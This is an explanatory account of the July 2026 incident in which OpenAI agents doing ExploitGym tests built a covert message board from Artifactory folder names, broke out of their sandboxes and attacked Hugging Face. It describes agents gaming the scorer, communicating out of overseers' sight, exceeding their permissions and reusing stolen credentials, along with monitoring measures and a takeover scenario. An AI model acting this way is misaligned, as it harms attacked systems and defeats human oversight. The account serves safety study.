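# The unsanctioned message board used by OpenAI agents in the July 2026 Hugging Face attack

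## The test, the models and the shared package server

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was running through a cybersecurity test found a way to write to one another, although OpenAI had intended each to work alone. They left messages as folder names on a server that supplied software packages. Between 8 and 13 July, they sent more than 70,000 messages and files over this improvised message board, much of it about how to cheat on the test. About 700 of the agents also took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

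An agent here is one run of an AI model that works on a task with tools such as a command line. It runs inside a sandbox, a closed computing environment that should cut it off from other agents and the internet. Most of what outsiders know about the episode comes from two reports dated 26 August 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did and why from their messages and transcripts, which OpenAI let the three researchers study on its premises. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI's own *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* covers the intrusion, the training of the models and the company's plans for tighter security.

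### How an ExploitGym task works

The test was ExploitGym (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a set of 898 tasks. Each task is to turn a known flaw in real software into a working attack, called an exploit. An exploit makes the program act for the attacker, whereas the flaw by itself may only crash it. Ordinary programs and code libraries account for 520 of the tasks, V8 (the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript) for 185, and the kernel at the core of the Linux operating system for 193. University researchers designed the test, with feedback and access to models from co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

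At the start of a task, the agent receives the target program's source code, a compiled copy, a description of one flaw and a short input that triggers it. By default it does not receive the developers' later patch for the flaw, because that would reveal the cause. The target runs on a separate machine. The agent can send it input as often as it likes and have it reset to a clean state when an attempt goes wrong.

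The target machine holds the flag, a secret string that the test generates. An agent can read the flag only by making the machine execute code with privileges the agent should not have, so having the string serves as proof of a successful attack. The run ends when the agent submits the flag, and an automated scorer then decides whether the agent has passed.

Wang and colleagues describe one success in detail. GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model, started from a five-line input that crashed only the debugging version of V8 and produced a harmless error message in the normal version. The agent worked out what the flaw depended on, found a variant that let it read memory it should not have seen, and built on that until it controlled the program and could retrieve the flag. The test's makers had turned off several standard defences for this task, and the attack failed when those were turned back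 on.

The published rules require an agent to capture the correct flag by exploiting the specified flaw. A second AI agent reads the full record of the attempt and judges whether it did so. This check is needed because real software usually contains several flaws, and an agent will often find an easier one. In the trials that Wang and colleagues ran, GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but only 120 of them through the assigned flaw. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview captured 226, including 157 through the assigned flaw.

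OpenAI's version of the scorer omitted the judge and only compared the flag with the right answer, as the company confirmed in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its summary for general readers. The agents had no way of knowing this and spent days trying to deceive the judge. They had been instructed to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail, and some of them later obtained the ExploitGym paper and read about the judge there.

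### Tasks with no solution

It is often hard to tell whether a flaw can be exploited. Many of the ExploitGym flaws come from automated tools that feed a program malformed input until something breaks, and an attacker may be unable to use a flaw found this way. One group of Linux tasks comes from a collection of flaws for which people had already submitted working exploits, but Wang and colleagues had no complete set of solutions for the whole test. They acknowledged that some failures may reflect flaws "where success is impossible".

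Wijk and colleagues call a task impossible if no attack through the specified flaw can reach the flag. The test's makers did not plan any such tasks. In one of them, the flaw was in code whose output the program discarded, so an attack there could not affect anything else. According to Wijk and colleagues, the makers of ExploitGym estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets are impossible. That is more than the 198 tasks for which no OpenAI model had produced a correct answer, but the two figures need not conflict, because a scorer that does not check which flaw was used will also pass an agent that reached the flag through a different one.

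What happens next depends a good deal on the model. In trials by Wang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro often concluded that a flaw was not exploitable and stopped. Opus 4.7 used an average of about 14 minutes of the two hours available for each task. Less often, an agent reached the same conclusion but then looked for an entirely different way in. The OpenAI agents in the July 2026 attack, by contrast, hardly ever stopped.

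### The two models

Most of those agents ran on a model that the public has never used. OpenAI calls it an "internal-only research model", and Wijk and colleagues call it HPIM, short for "highly-persistent internal model". The research model is comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released. OpenAI trained it to advance persistence and collaboration between agents, among other capabilities. A persistent model keeps working on a long problem when a less persistent one would give up, which is useful to customers who need an agent to finish a large piece of software. Agents normally collaborate through an official tool that lets a model start a few helper agents, divide a task among them and exchange information. Agents working on separate ExploitGym tasks were not supposed to have any contact with each other.

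OpenAI did not build the research model for release, and only a small number of its staff used it. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called it "an even more capable pre-release model", which suggested that it would be released. A week later the company said the model was a research prototype that it had never intended to release and had since deactivated and encrypted.

Wijk and colleagues understood from OpenAI that the research model was neither a helpful-only model (one trained without the usual refusals) nor one built with a dangerous tendency so that researchers could study it. GPT-5.6 Sol was not a helpful-only model either.

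Wijk and colleagues estimate that the research model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved in the attack and GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5%, though they could not exclude a few agents from other models. Sol's share looks somewhat larger on the message board as a whole. OpenAI searched its ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July for agents that had interacted with the board and found 1,074 from the research model and 122 from Sol, so Sol made up about one in ten. These shares don't show how prone each model was to join in, because they also depend on how many runs of each OpenAI had started.

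### Why OpenAI switched the cyber safeguards off

When customers use an OpenAI model, separate systems called classifiers detect and block dangerous requests. OpenAI turned off the cybersecurity classifiers for ExploitGym. It runs such tests to learn the most an attacker could do with a model, then uses the results to decide what safeguards the model needs before release.

Wang and colleagues provide some evidence for this reasoning. They ran the test on GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's default filters in place, and the filters stopped every attempt. In 88.2% of cases they did so before the agent took any action, and in the rest the agent got no further than looking around. A company that tested its models this way would learn how good its filters were but almost nothing about the models. Wang and colleagues therefore ran their main trials under special programmes that lift the filters for approved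 security research. Models still retain what they learned in training when the filters are lifted, and GPT-5.4 declined 36 of the tasks on safety grounds.

In July the agents ran without the classifiers and without two other safeguards. One was the system prompt of OpenAI's commercial products, the standing instructions that, among other things, tell a model to stay within bounds. The other was auto-review, in which a second model examines risky actions before they take effect. Leaving these out made sense for measuring ability, but it meant that little except the sandbox contained a model that had been told to attack software.

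### One server for every sandbox

On 7 July OpenAI began launching several large ExploitGym experiments. Wijk and colleagues report that these involved at least tens of thousands of agents running in parallel, with widely varying budgets. A budget limits how much work an agent may do before it has to submit. Wang and colleagues had set a two-hour limit for their main trials, but many of OpenAI's agents ran for several days, and the company let some of them reason far more than any of its products allow. Because there were only 898 tasks, many agents worked on the same task at the same time.

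Each agent had its own sandbox, with a command line, Python and the means to install more software. OpenAI controlled each sandbox's outside connections separately from the sandbox itself, and allowed no direct internet access for these runs. OpenAI says agents in most of its training and testing "are meant to remain isolated from one another".

Complete isolation would have been awkward, however, because agents need packages to compile an old program or analyse a crash. Packages are ready-made pieces of code that other people maintain, and programmers normally download them from public collections on the internet. OpenAI therefore hosted its own copy of Artifactory, a commercial product from JFrog. When an agent requested a package, Artifactory fetched it from the public collection, passed it on and saved it in a store called a cache, from which it supplied the next agent that wanted the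 same package. Agents could thus install what they needed without accessing the internet themselves, and installation kept working when a public site was slow or down.

This arrangement is fairly common, and OpenAI saw it as a security measure because it reduced the number of machines connected directly to the internet. But every sandbox could reach Artifactory, and Artifactory could reach the internet, so anyone who could make the server fetch something other than a package would have an indirect way out. The agents did this by exploiting flaws in Artifactory that were unknown at the time.

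The message board was possible because all the agents used the same instance of Artifactory, which, as Wijk and colleagues understand it, is not explicitly designed to hide users' activity from one another or to stop them from communicating through it. That hardly matters for its usual customers, because their users are colleagues who save time by sharing a store. In OpenAI's case, the users were agents, and keeping them separate from one another was part of the test.

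OpenAI seems to have thought mainly about the boundary between the sandboxes and the outside. Its technical report lists the risks that the network controls were meant to address: unauthorised outbound traffic, connections to forbidden destinations, and too little insight into what a model was doing on the network. The list may not be exhaustive, but it does not include contact between sandboxes. An agent could detect the others without a break-in. The minimal permissions it needed to install packages also let it create folders in the cache, where traces of other agents' installations were visible before any agent had tried to leave a message.

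## How the message board began and how agents found it

Agents began leaving notes for one another on Artifactory in May, before the July board existed. They first did so in training runs unrelated to ExploitGym. In a training run, a model attempts many tasks and the developer adjusts it to favour the behaviour that scored well.

### The notes of May and June

On 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to several Google Drive links, but its sandbox had no internet access, so OpenAI had unintentionally set it an impossible task. The agent spent a long time looking for a workaround and tried to make Artifactory fetch the linked material. This failed, but in trying, the agent happened to write a file to the server. It was probably not the first to do so, as OpenAI's technical report lists agents writing a file to Artifactory as early as 20 April. Nothing in the report suggests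 that either file was a message.

The first known message dates from 12 May. An agent needed a protein database file it could not access. It reasoned that an agent in another sandbox might have the file and might see a note on the shared server, so it left one: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" OpenAI mentions no reply. The next day, another agent in the same experiment needed the same file and looked for it on the public internet, which the experiment allowed.

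Also on 13 May, agents that were probing Artifactory for their own reasons began to come across such notes. According to Willison's (2026) *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, a chronology compiled from OpenAI's August talk at the Black Hat security conference, the agents found the notes while browsing the server's file listings, then started to read and write messages themselves. They did not have to break into anything, because the shared login that OpenAI had given them to install packages also let them write files that other agents could read.

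Over the next six weeks the agents went from asking for missing files to sharing ways of breaking in. By 26 May some had found an indirect route to the internet through Artifactory, partly using information from the board. OpenAI dates the first confirmed two-way exchange on a second Artifactory server to 17 June. On 26 June agents explained a break-in technique to one another on the board, and later that day some of them gained administrator access to Artifactory. From then until 4 July they used the board to share commands, results and credentials.

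Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from this period, a record of the reasoning and actions of the agent that OpenAI believes was the first to gain administrator access. It shows that agent discovering the board. In their paraphrase, the agent noticed that others with different tasks were misusing "properties" to make a bulletin board and were trying to help one another. Properties are labels that Artifactory can attach to stored items, so by late June agents were no longer relying on files alone.

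On 11 June, according to Willison, OpenAI began training a new "highly persistent" model that had access to Artifactory and could benefit from the messages earlier models had left. This appears to be the research model that drove most of the activity in July, since OpenAI says the research model was trained while the board existed. The model therefore had the chance to learn from that board before it started another.

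### An outage and an empty server

Late on 4 July, heavy agent activity overwhelmed Artifactory and took it out of service. The next day, staff investigated and found that agents had taken control of the server. OpenAI took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. At 01:16 on 6 July (all times are UTC), OpenAI brought a rebuilt server online. The new server started empty, and OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that none of the old messages remained on it.

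The board's messages most likely disappeared because OpenAI replaced the server that held them, although early news coverage suggested that the company had deliberately targeted the board. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had cleared the board and patched the flaw by 6 July, and believed it had fixed the problem. Forlini's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reported that the company discovered the messages and shut the operation down. The technical report that OpenAI published three weeks later instead describes the server rebuild as a response to the break-in, and adds that the leaders in charge of incident response were not aware of the board's existence or significance at the time.

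OpenAI removed the shared login from new runs, blocked the routes by which agents had become administrators, and restricted the types of request they could send. These repairs made it harder to take over the server but did not stop agents from creating folders, which Willison says they could do without logging in. The loss of the shared login may explain why agents wrote messages in folder names in July after using files in May, though OpenAI does not say so.

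OpenAI allowed cybersecurity tests to resume on 7 July. The earliest transcript that Wijk and colleagues studied begins at around 21:00 that evening. At 00:06 on 8 July, an agent reached a public bug-tracking site through the rebuilt server.

### 8 July: two boards in one day

The first board on the new server consisted of made-up page names rather than folders. Agents asked Artifactory for discussion pages with these names on a software-hosting site, and Artifactory stored the names in its cache, where other agents could read them. Some agents were communicating this way by about 17:00 on 8 July. The example messages that Wijk and colleagues print are about working out a task's flag without attacking the target. The researchers could not date these messages individually, and some may be later than the main board.

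The agent that started the main board was unaware of the smaller one. It later called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. Its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, shows what it did.

PHASEONE10841 began by searching Artifactory for code or other information that might help with its task. It found that it could browse the server without logging in, and then that it could create folders in one part of the cache. It created a number of test folders to find the limits of this ability and see whether it could use it to cheat. These folders were not yet meant as messages.

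Seven hours after that discovery, the agent had concluded that its task was impossible, because the program discarded the output of the code that contained the flaw. By then it had also noticed that many other agents were using the same server. "Could communicate via cache names!" it wrote, and reasoned that some of the others might have the same task or a related one. At about 23:00 it created a folder with this name:

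zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA

PHASEONE is the program component under attack, and ARV010841 is the flaw. "No consumer" refers to the discarded output. The rest of the message asks for ideas. An outsider could hardly make sense of this, but other agents often understood equally cryptic messages at once. Wijk and colleagues, who note this, suggest that the agents shared context because they ran on the same or similar models and worked on similar tasks.

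OpenAI gives an earlier time for the start of the board. Its timeline puts the first folder-name message after the rebuild at 16:01 on 8 July, seven hours before PHASEONE10841 asked for help. The two accounts may well describe different stages of the same agent's work, since PHASEONE10841 would have discovered that it could create folders at 16:00. If so, the 16:01 entry records one of its test folders, which counts as part of the message board only in hindsight. The entry is less likely to come from the smaller board, because that board's users requested invented pages and did not create folders.

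This connection is an inference and appears in neither report. Wijk and colleagues also had to reconstruct when individual actions happened. Their estimates are usually accurate to within a few minutes, but can be off by hours in stretches where an agent rarely saw the time.

### How newcomers found the board

According to the transcripts, the message board began haphazardly, when an agent that was stuck left a request for help without knowing whether anyone would read it. Other agents happened upon the request and answered it or added their own. Forlini makes the board's origin sound more coordinated, describing the agents as persistent in the face of OpenAI's attempt to stop them and writing that they "spun up a new version" of the old board.

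When messages began to pour in, PHASEONE10841 wrongly concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same moment. It apparently did not realise that they had got the idea from its own folder.

The spread of the "zz" prefix supports the view that they did. PHASEONE10841 began its first message with "zz", and agents used the prefix consistently from then on. The tool that agents normally used to read the cache listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, and Wijk and colleagues believe the prefix was meant to put messages at the top. PHASEONE10841 may have got the idea from a repository called "zzhacked" that it saw when it first looked at the cache.

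The "zz" prefix mattered because of where it placed messages in the list. Without it, a newcomer could easily have missed them among the other entries. When OpenAI copied this part of the cache on 20 July, it contained about 20 million files and folders, of which only about 1.2 million began with "zz". Most of the others seem to have been by-products of agents' attempts to reach websites or send data through Artifactory. The prefix may also help to explain why this board soon overtook the smaller one, though Wijk and colleagues do not offer a reason.

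Most newcomers seem to have reached the board by much the same route as its founder:

- The agent fails to make its assigned flaw work, often because the task is impossible.
- It looks for another way to pass. Since its target is a piece of existing software, it may think of downloading a different version or looking online for a known attack.
- It has no direct internet access, so it turns to Artifactory and starts to explore what the server can do.
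- In the cache it finds traces of packages and pages that other agents have requested, and realises that it is not alone.
- It sees the folder names at the top of the list, reads them and creates one of its own.

Figures from OpenAI fit this sequence. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, which make up only 22% of the test. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to take part. An agent that solved its task quickly had no reason to explore, and one with a small reasoning budget might use it up before finding anything.

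Agents needed no invitation, account or special software to post, and Wijk and colleagues found that newcomers immediately worked out how.

Many agents were excited to find the board. One wrote in its chain of thought, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", and then, "We've found other agents!" Another called the cache "a covert mailbox among agents" and wondered whether some of the messages were meant for it. A third was more businesslike and, in the investigators' paraphrase, wanted to understand the board's history first. It thought it should use the channel because hundreds of agents might be running in parallel, some with the same task. Wijk and colleagues describe great excitement as a common reaction, but they did not measure how common it was, and they used AI tools to search the transcripts for striking passages.

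### Growth over five days

Within an hour of the first message, another agent posted a theory of how ExploitGym generates its flags, which turned out to be correct. Agents that arrived later found this theory as well as the original request for help. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, not counting files, or about 22 each. After six hours, the totals were 76 agents and 1,953 messages, so the board grew more slowly in the second three hours than in the first.

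On the first evening, the agents posted many questions and requests. Later they mostly shared information and ideas. PHASEONE10841 remained active, and the next morning it handed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget.

The number of participants rose steeply again when OpenAI launched more sets of agents on 10 and 11 July. The new agents found thousands of messages already on the board, including answers to many of the questions they would have asked. When the attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours. The rate of messages peaked that day, as most of the active agents turned to the attack.

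By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had taken part, a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. The exact share is unknown because OpenAI withheld the total.

Agents also kept communicating in other ways. Some attached properties to items in the cache, as others had done in June, and some exchanged files through outside services. Wijk and colleagues consider these channels minor. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication through Artifactory in this period, and a less careful check by Wijk and colleagues supports that estimate.

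### The mass exit of 12 July

At around 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped running at the same time. Wijk and colleagues had used GPT-5.6 Sol to identify the eleven most important coordinators of the attack on Hugging Face, and all eleven were gone by early that morning.

Nobody has publicly explained why many agents stopped at about the same time. Agents normally stop when they submit an answer or exhaust their budget, but budgets varied widely, and many of the agents that stopped came from two batches with different starting times. The agents often talked about their remaining budgets, but Wijk and colleagues did not see them discuss a moment when many of them would run out together. The researchers think an outside process probably ended the runs, but they did not examine the ends of the transcripts to confirm this.

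A deliberate move against the board seems unlikely. OpenAI says it detected suspicious activity only on 19 July, and its list of key events has no entry for the exit. A technical failure or a routine decision to end some experiments would fit the facts better, though there is no direct evidence for either.

Whatever the cause, most of these agents were probably never able to submit an answer, so it is unclear whether their days of work on the board would have helped them pass.

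On 13 July Hugging Face locked out the agents still inside its systems. Some of them did not understand what had happened. One got an error message, guessed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover. Another found that a stolen credential no longer worked and posted this on the board. Other agents had gone back to attacking Artifactory, and that morning they gained administrator access to the rebuilt server. By the end of the day activity on the board had dropped significantly, though it did not stop.

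### The board after 13 July

The investigation by Wijk and colleagues covered events only up to 13 July, so much less is known about the following week. An agent's memory ended with its run, but the messages stayed on the server, and agents that started days later rediscovered them. These agents also adopted some of their predecessors' habits, such as signing messages cryptographically to prove who had sent them.

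The surviving entries suggest that this revival was modest. They run up to 19 July, but fewer than 400 of the text messages that Wijk and colleagues categorised date from after 13 July, compared with tens of thousands before. About 700 of the nearly 5,900 files also date from this later period. The true number of messages could be higher, because the categories rely on naming habits that the investigators had observed, and they could not classify about 6,600 other later entries.

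On 19 July, agents in a separate test run found code and an encrypted signing key that earlier agents had left in parts of the Artifactory cache that anyone could read. The new agents used these to make themselves administrators of Artifactory again, without having to repeat the original break-in. OpenAI does not say whether the files were on the message board itself or elsewhere in the cache.

What the previous week's agents had left behind gave a head start to agents running on a different model. This was another internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release. It belonged to the same family as Astra, the company's next model at the time, but had different later-stage training.

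An alert at 12:03 that day led OpenAI to investigate, and at 17:37 its staff began to stop the ExploitGym runs. In the first hours of 20 July they disabled 311 Artifactory repositories (separate sections of the server's storage) that agents had used for message-board communication. The main board occupied only one repository, so agents had evidently left messages in many others, though OpenAI does not say how much they used each one. The company then blocked its research sandboxes from reaching Artifactory, and later removed the server from that environment.

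## What OpenAI, the investigators and outside critics conclude from it

People largely agree on the main events but disagree about what they mean. Some see an early sign that companies could lose control of AI systems. Others see a hacking test that OpenAI ran in a poorly secured environment, and think talk of swarms and rogue machines distracts from that.

### A rare combination of conditions

OpenAI accepts that its agents were misaligned, meaning they acted against the aims their developers had set for them. It attributes this to an "outlier scenario" in which ExploitGym contained impossible tasks, the agents persisted with them for a very long time, and messages from other agents drew them away from their original goal. The argument depends on these factors occurring together, because an agent that gives up on an impossible task has no reason to attack anything else, and a persistent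 agent working alone has only its own discoveries to build on.

OpenAI does not consider communication between agents a fault in itself, and its official collaboration tool depends on it. Agents using that tool all work on the same task. On the board, agents with unrelated tasks communicated through a channel that nobody had provided for them, and OpenAI had not trained them for such a situation. OpenAI found that they did not consistently distrust goals from other agents. An agent with doubts about attacking Hugging Face could lose them once another agent told it to go ahead.

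OpenAI also argues that its models would have behaved very differently inside its products. After the incident, it built a test of how readily a model attacks systems outside its ExploitGym task. In preliminary experiments, adding the system prompt and surrounding software from its products could make such attacks more than 100 times rarer. OpenAI then ran auto-review, its system for checking risky actions, on some records from the incident and found that the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested.

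OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour, but did not use them on the July tests. OpenAI says the version it now uses would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If so, the natural remedy is to give internal tests the same protection as the company's products. OpenAI now requires these monitors whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning (training by reward) or in a test.

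OpenAI is also changing its training to teach its models to stop or ask for clarification when a task is broken, to distrust instructions from agents without authority, and to stay within their permissions over long tasks even if they come across stolen passwords or persuasive peers.

OpenAI calls the episode an outlier, but also a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. The circumstances may have been unusual, but the company expects many other models, including ones anyone can download, to have comparable abilities soon. It believes this was the first known case of an automated collective of agents attacking without authorisation, and expects criminals and hostile states to build such collectives on purpose. A company defending against one could no longer assume that a complex attack needs people to direct every step.

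OpenAI is less definite about its own part. It wrote in the summary for general readers that some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, but used "could have" in the technical report published the same day.

### Agents that knew they were out of bounds

Wijk and colleagues put more weight on what the agents were trying to do together. In their account, the agents used much of the board to work out how to make a cheat look legitimate to the scorer. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that work, and the agents seem to have wanted mainly to learn how the scorer operated. They knew the attack was outside their assigned task, and many said so in their reasoning. Some had ethical doubts, but these rarely changed what they did.

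The agents often called themselves a "collective", and Wijk and colleagues found that many acted as if they belonged to one. They shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks. Some also risked failing their own tasks in order to obtain information for the others, which the investigators call self-risking experiments.

This willingness matters for the boldest claim in the investigation, that the group reached milestones which even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. For example, some information about the scorer becomes available only after an agent has submitted its answer, when its run is over and it can no longer use anything it might learn. Other agents can use that information if the first agent leaves behind a program that reports it to the board.

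Wijk and colleagues write that the agents put great effort into fooling the automated judge but only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

The investigation only partly explains what caused the misbehaviour. At OpenAI's request, one of the seven questions it agreed with the investigators was whether ExploitGym itself had contributed. Wijk and colleagues conclude that it had, mainly through its impossible tasks. They did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, because the agreement excluded these questions. They do report one researcher's suggestion that agents may have accepted assignments from strangers because OpenAI had trained them to collaborate.

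### A step towards losing control

Speaking for themselves, two of the three investigators have since drawn broader conclusions. Ajeya Cotra at first thought the incident was much less serious. She assumed that a few agents had escaped their sandboxes separately, or that one agent had started several helpers, and that they had attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to their tasks. By the end, she was convinced that it was a major warning shot and possibly the last one.

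Cotra compares the incident with the cheating that was publicly known six months earlier. A typical case then involved a single agent that rewrote the tests for its own code or opened a file of answers it was not supposed to see. In July, more than a thousand agents worked on projects that outlasted individual runs, and they put real effort into hiding what they did. She says the incident feels more than halfway from those earlier cases to a full AI takeover. She is describing the size of the step, not estimating the probability of a takeover.

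The takeover Cotra describes would begin inside an AI company. If agents became more cooperative, ambitious and deceptive by another jump of this size, they might try hard to keep a group of copies running there without the company's knowledge. Cotra thinks the leading models will probably be capable of this by about the end of February 2027, within six months of when she wrote. The hidden group could then weaken the company's monitoring and recruit newer, more capable models. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the group could come to control the development of later systems. Governments and armed forces might by then depend on those systems too, which would make it possible for the group to gain military power. Cotra considers this whole sequence plausible but gives no date for the later stages.

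Cotra acknowledges that the July agents did little to hide from people, but she does not find this very reassuring. The agents were concentrating on an automated judge, and she thinks they could easily have been stealthier had they been worried about human investigators instead. Future groups may be better hidden, and companies may patch over the visible problems, so she is not sure that anyone will get such a clear warning again.

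Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, is more concerned with whether people can supervise such groups at all. He mainly concludes that people don't yet have good methods for understanding the actions and goals of a "swarm" of AI agents. The investigators had AI tools about as capable as the agents they were studying, but still missed central parts of the story until near the end of the investigation. He believes their overall picture was reasonable in the end, but he thinks AI systems are getting better at pursuing large, unwanted projects faster than they are getting better at helping people oversee them.

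He also thinks this case was easier to investigate than later ones will be. The agents reasoned and wrote to each other in ordinary language, but future models may do much of their reasoning in internal computations that nobody can read. These agents were not generally much more capable than people. The amount of activity was huge, but small compared with what Greenblatt expects when teams of agents run entire companies. The investigators also had no strong reason to think that the AI tools helping them would sabotage the work.

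### The case for an ordinary engineering failure

In the AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test*, Heidy Khlaaf blames OpenAI for neglecting basic engineering practices that could have prevented the incident entirely: "they just didn't do the basics". Khlaaf, who works at the institute and was once a safety engineer at OpenAI, rejects the idea that the models went rogue. She thinks it suits OpenAI if people believe its models have intentions of their own, because the company can then escape responsibility and present its products as extremely powerful.

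*Models Don't Go Rogue*, an essay by Eryk Salvaggio in Cybernetic Forests, makes the argument more fully. OpenAI removed the safeguards, set tasks with no answer and no proper way to quit, left a route to the internet open, and then did not monitor the models. These human decisions make the result much less mysterious. Salvaggio suggests that the models were more "off leash" than rogue. He argues that describing the episode as something the AI did loses sight of the people who designed the system and could have stopped it.

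OpenAI says in its defence that it had tested the sandbox and that the agents got out by combining previously unknown flaws in Artifactory. That is a serious answer to criticism about the internet access, but a weaker one about the message board, because the agents needed no unknown flaw to create folders that others could read. OpenAI's repairs also lend the critics some support, since it is now building more isolated sandboxes and a network in which the failure of one supporting service should no longer be enough to open a way to the internet.

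Some experts objected to the word "rogue" before OpenAI disclosed the message board, so they could not take it into account. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor, told Scientific American in July that this was not a case of a machine "running amok". In *Did OpenAI’s New Model Go Rogue?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport pointed out that agents in ExploitGym often attack through a different flaw from the one they are told to use. He took this as a sign that language models are unpredictable. He described the model as producing a bad plan, which the software around it then tried to carry out.

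### One model run many times

Others object mainly to the language. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described three successive "AI civilisations" whose members communicated in secret, sacrificed themselves for one another and could rebuild after being wiped out. Ann Dooms, a professor at the Brussels university VUB, criticised his account for describing software as if it were human, and noted that it had brought him enormous visibility.

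Salvaggio thinks such descriptions are misleading because "1,200 agents" sounds like 1,200 independent minds, when in practice, he writes, it is one model run 1,200 times. (Strictly, it was two models.) Copies of a model share the same training, so they tend to approach a problem in similar ways. Running many copies may give a company more chances to catch a mistake, or the copies may repeat the same mistake. Beyond a certain number, extra agents mostly duplicate each other.

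If that is right, the board is less surprising, because hundreds of agents so alike could settle on the same plan. Salvaggio calls the result a "stochastic flock", a play on "stochastic parrot", which is a critical name for a language model that recombines patterns from its training text without understanding them. He accepts that such a flock can do troubling things, but he thinks words like "swarm" and "hive mind" encourage people to imagine a mind at work and make the episode seem more frightening than it was.

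Venkatesh Rao, in *Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident*, finds the evidence much stranger than either "AI civilization" or "bad sandbox" suggests. He cites an Isaac Asimov story in which a robot called Cutie runs a space station well while believing it serves a divine Master. The belief is false and does not explain why Cutie's methods work, but Cutie might not follow them without it. Rao calls the belief an "operative fiction".

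The agents' talk of a collective could be similar. When an agent writes that it should obey the collective, that sentence becomes part of the text from which the model produces its next action. The sentence may therefore affect what the agent does even if there is no collective in any deeper sense. Readers would miss this effect if they treated the sentence as either decoration or a truthful report of the agent's motives.

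### What the training rewarded

Criticism of OpenAI also covers how it trained the models. In Cybernetic Forests, Salvaggio writes that a company which optimises a model to find exploits should expect it to find them, and prepare for that. He is equally unsurprised that models OpenAI had trained to work together passed messages to each other.

OpenAI's own findings strengthen this argument. OpenAI reviewed the research model's training and found that the training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating or breaking into parts of their environment, and that such behaviour had become more common as training went on. In rare cases, agents without the official collaboration tool had improvised their own channel, and training had reinforced that too.

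These findings make the "outlier scenario" look less like a coincidence. OpenAI deliberately made the research model persistent, and it acknowledges that when training at such a large scale, it is difficult to ensure that every task can be solved as intended. A persistent model is therefore bound to meet impossible tasks, and if cheating has worked before, it is likely to try cheating again. Better sandboxes and fixes for individual loopholes would limit the damage, but a model that has learned to look for loopholes would still be inclined to look for others.

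OpenAI would dispute the conclusion more than the evidence. It says it has patched the vast majority of the unintended shortcuts it has observed. It also points out that acceptable and unacceptable shortcuts are hard to tell apart in training, because developers sometimes want an intelligent agent to find a hidden shortcut.

### Four questions in dispute

The disagreements come down to four questions:

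- How much did the coordination achieve? Wijk and colleagues believe that the agents accomplished things together that none of them could probably have done alone. Salvaggio's argument suggests that many of them merely repeated each other's work.
- What moved the agents? They wrote about helping their peers and the collective, and Cotra takes this seriously as a form of altruism. It could also be a habit left over from training in teamwork, or a way of talking that shaped their actions without explaining them.
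- Was the episode foreseeable? OpenAI describes a rare and unexpected combination of events. Khlaaf and Salvaggio think that the company's own decisions made trouble likely.
- How good is the record? Almost everything known about the agents' aims comes from what they wrote, and the investigators had to rely on AI tools to read most of it.

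## How the agents organised their communication

Most of the entries the agents put on the board were pieces of files. OpenAI's copy of the board contains 1,200,597 entries that begin with "zz", and Wijk and colleagues identified 1,048,169 of them, or 87%, as pieces of 5,855 files, an average of about 180 entries per file. A folder name can hold only a short text, so an agent sharing a file had to convert it into a long string of characters, cut the string into pieces and create a folder for each piece. Any agent that wanted the file had to collect the pieces and reassemble them, and many agents used scripts for this.

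Wijk and colleagues decoded 4,489 of the files, most of them compressed archives. The other 1,366 were damaged or incomplete. These tended to be larger, averaging 314 entries each, compared with 138 for the files that decoded. In some cases the sender seems to have stopped before posting every piece.

Some of the files were very influential. Wijk and colleagues had a model rate how much each post changed what its readers did, and the top-rated post was a bundle of code for one of the agents' joint projects.

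A further 81,751 entries fitted none of the researchers' categories. Most look like stray pieces of files, but a few thousand are probably ordinary messages.

### What kinds of message they sent

Wijk and colleagues sorted the remaining entries, the text messages, mainly by their opening words. For 7 to 13 July the result was as follows:

| Type | Messages | Share | Typical opening words |
|---|---|---|---|
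| Information or ideas | 37,386 | 53% | ANSWER, NOTE, IDEA, URGENT |
| Questions or requests | 19,261 | 27% | ASK, HELP, REVIEW |
| Results | 6,716 | 10% | RESULT, DONE, FAIL |
| Coordination | 3,810 | 5% | ASSIGN, HOLD, VETO, GO |
| Automated logs | 3,115 | 4% | No common pattern |
| Total | 70,288 | | |

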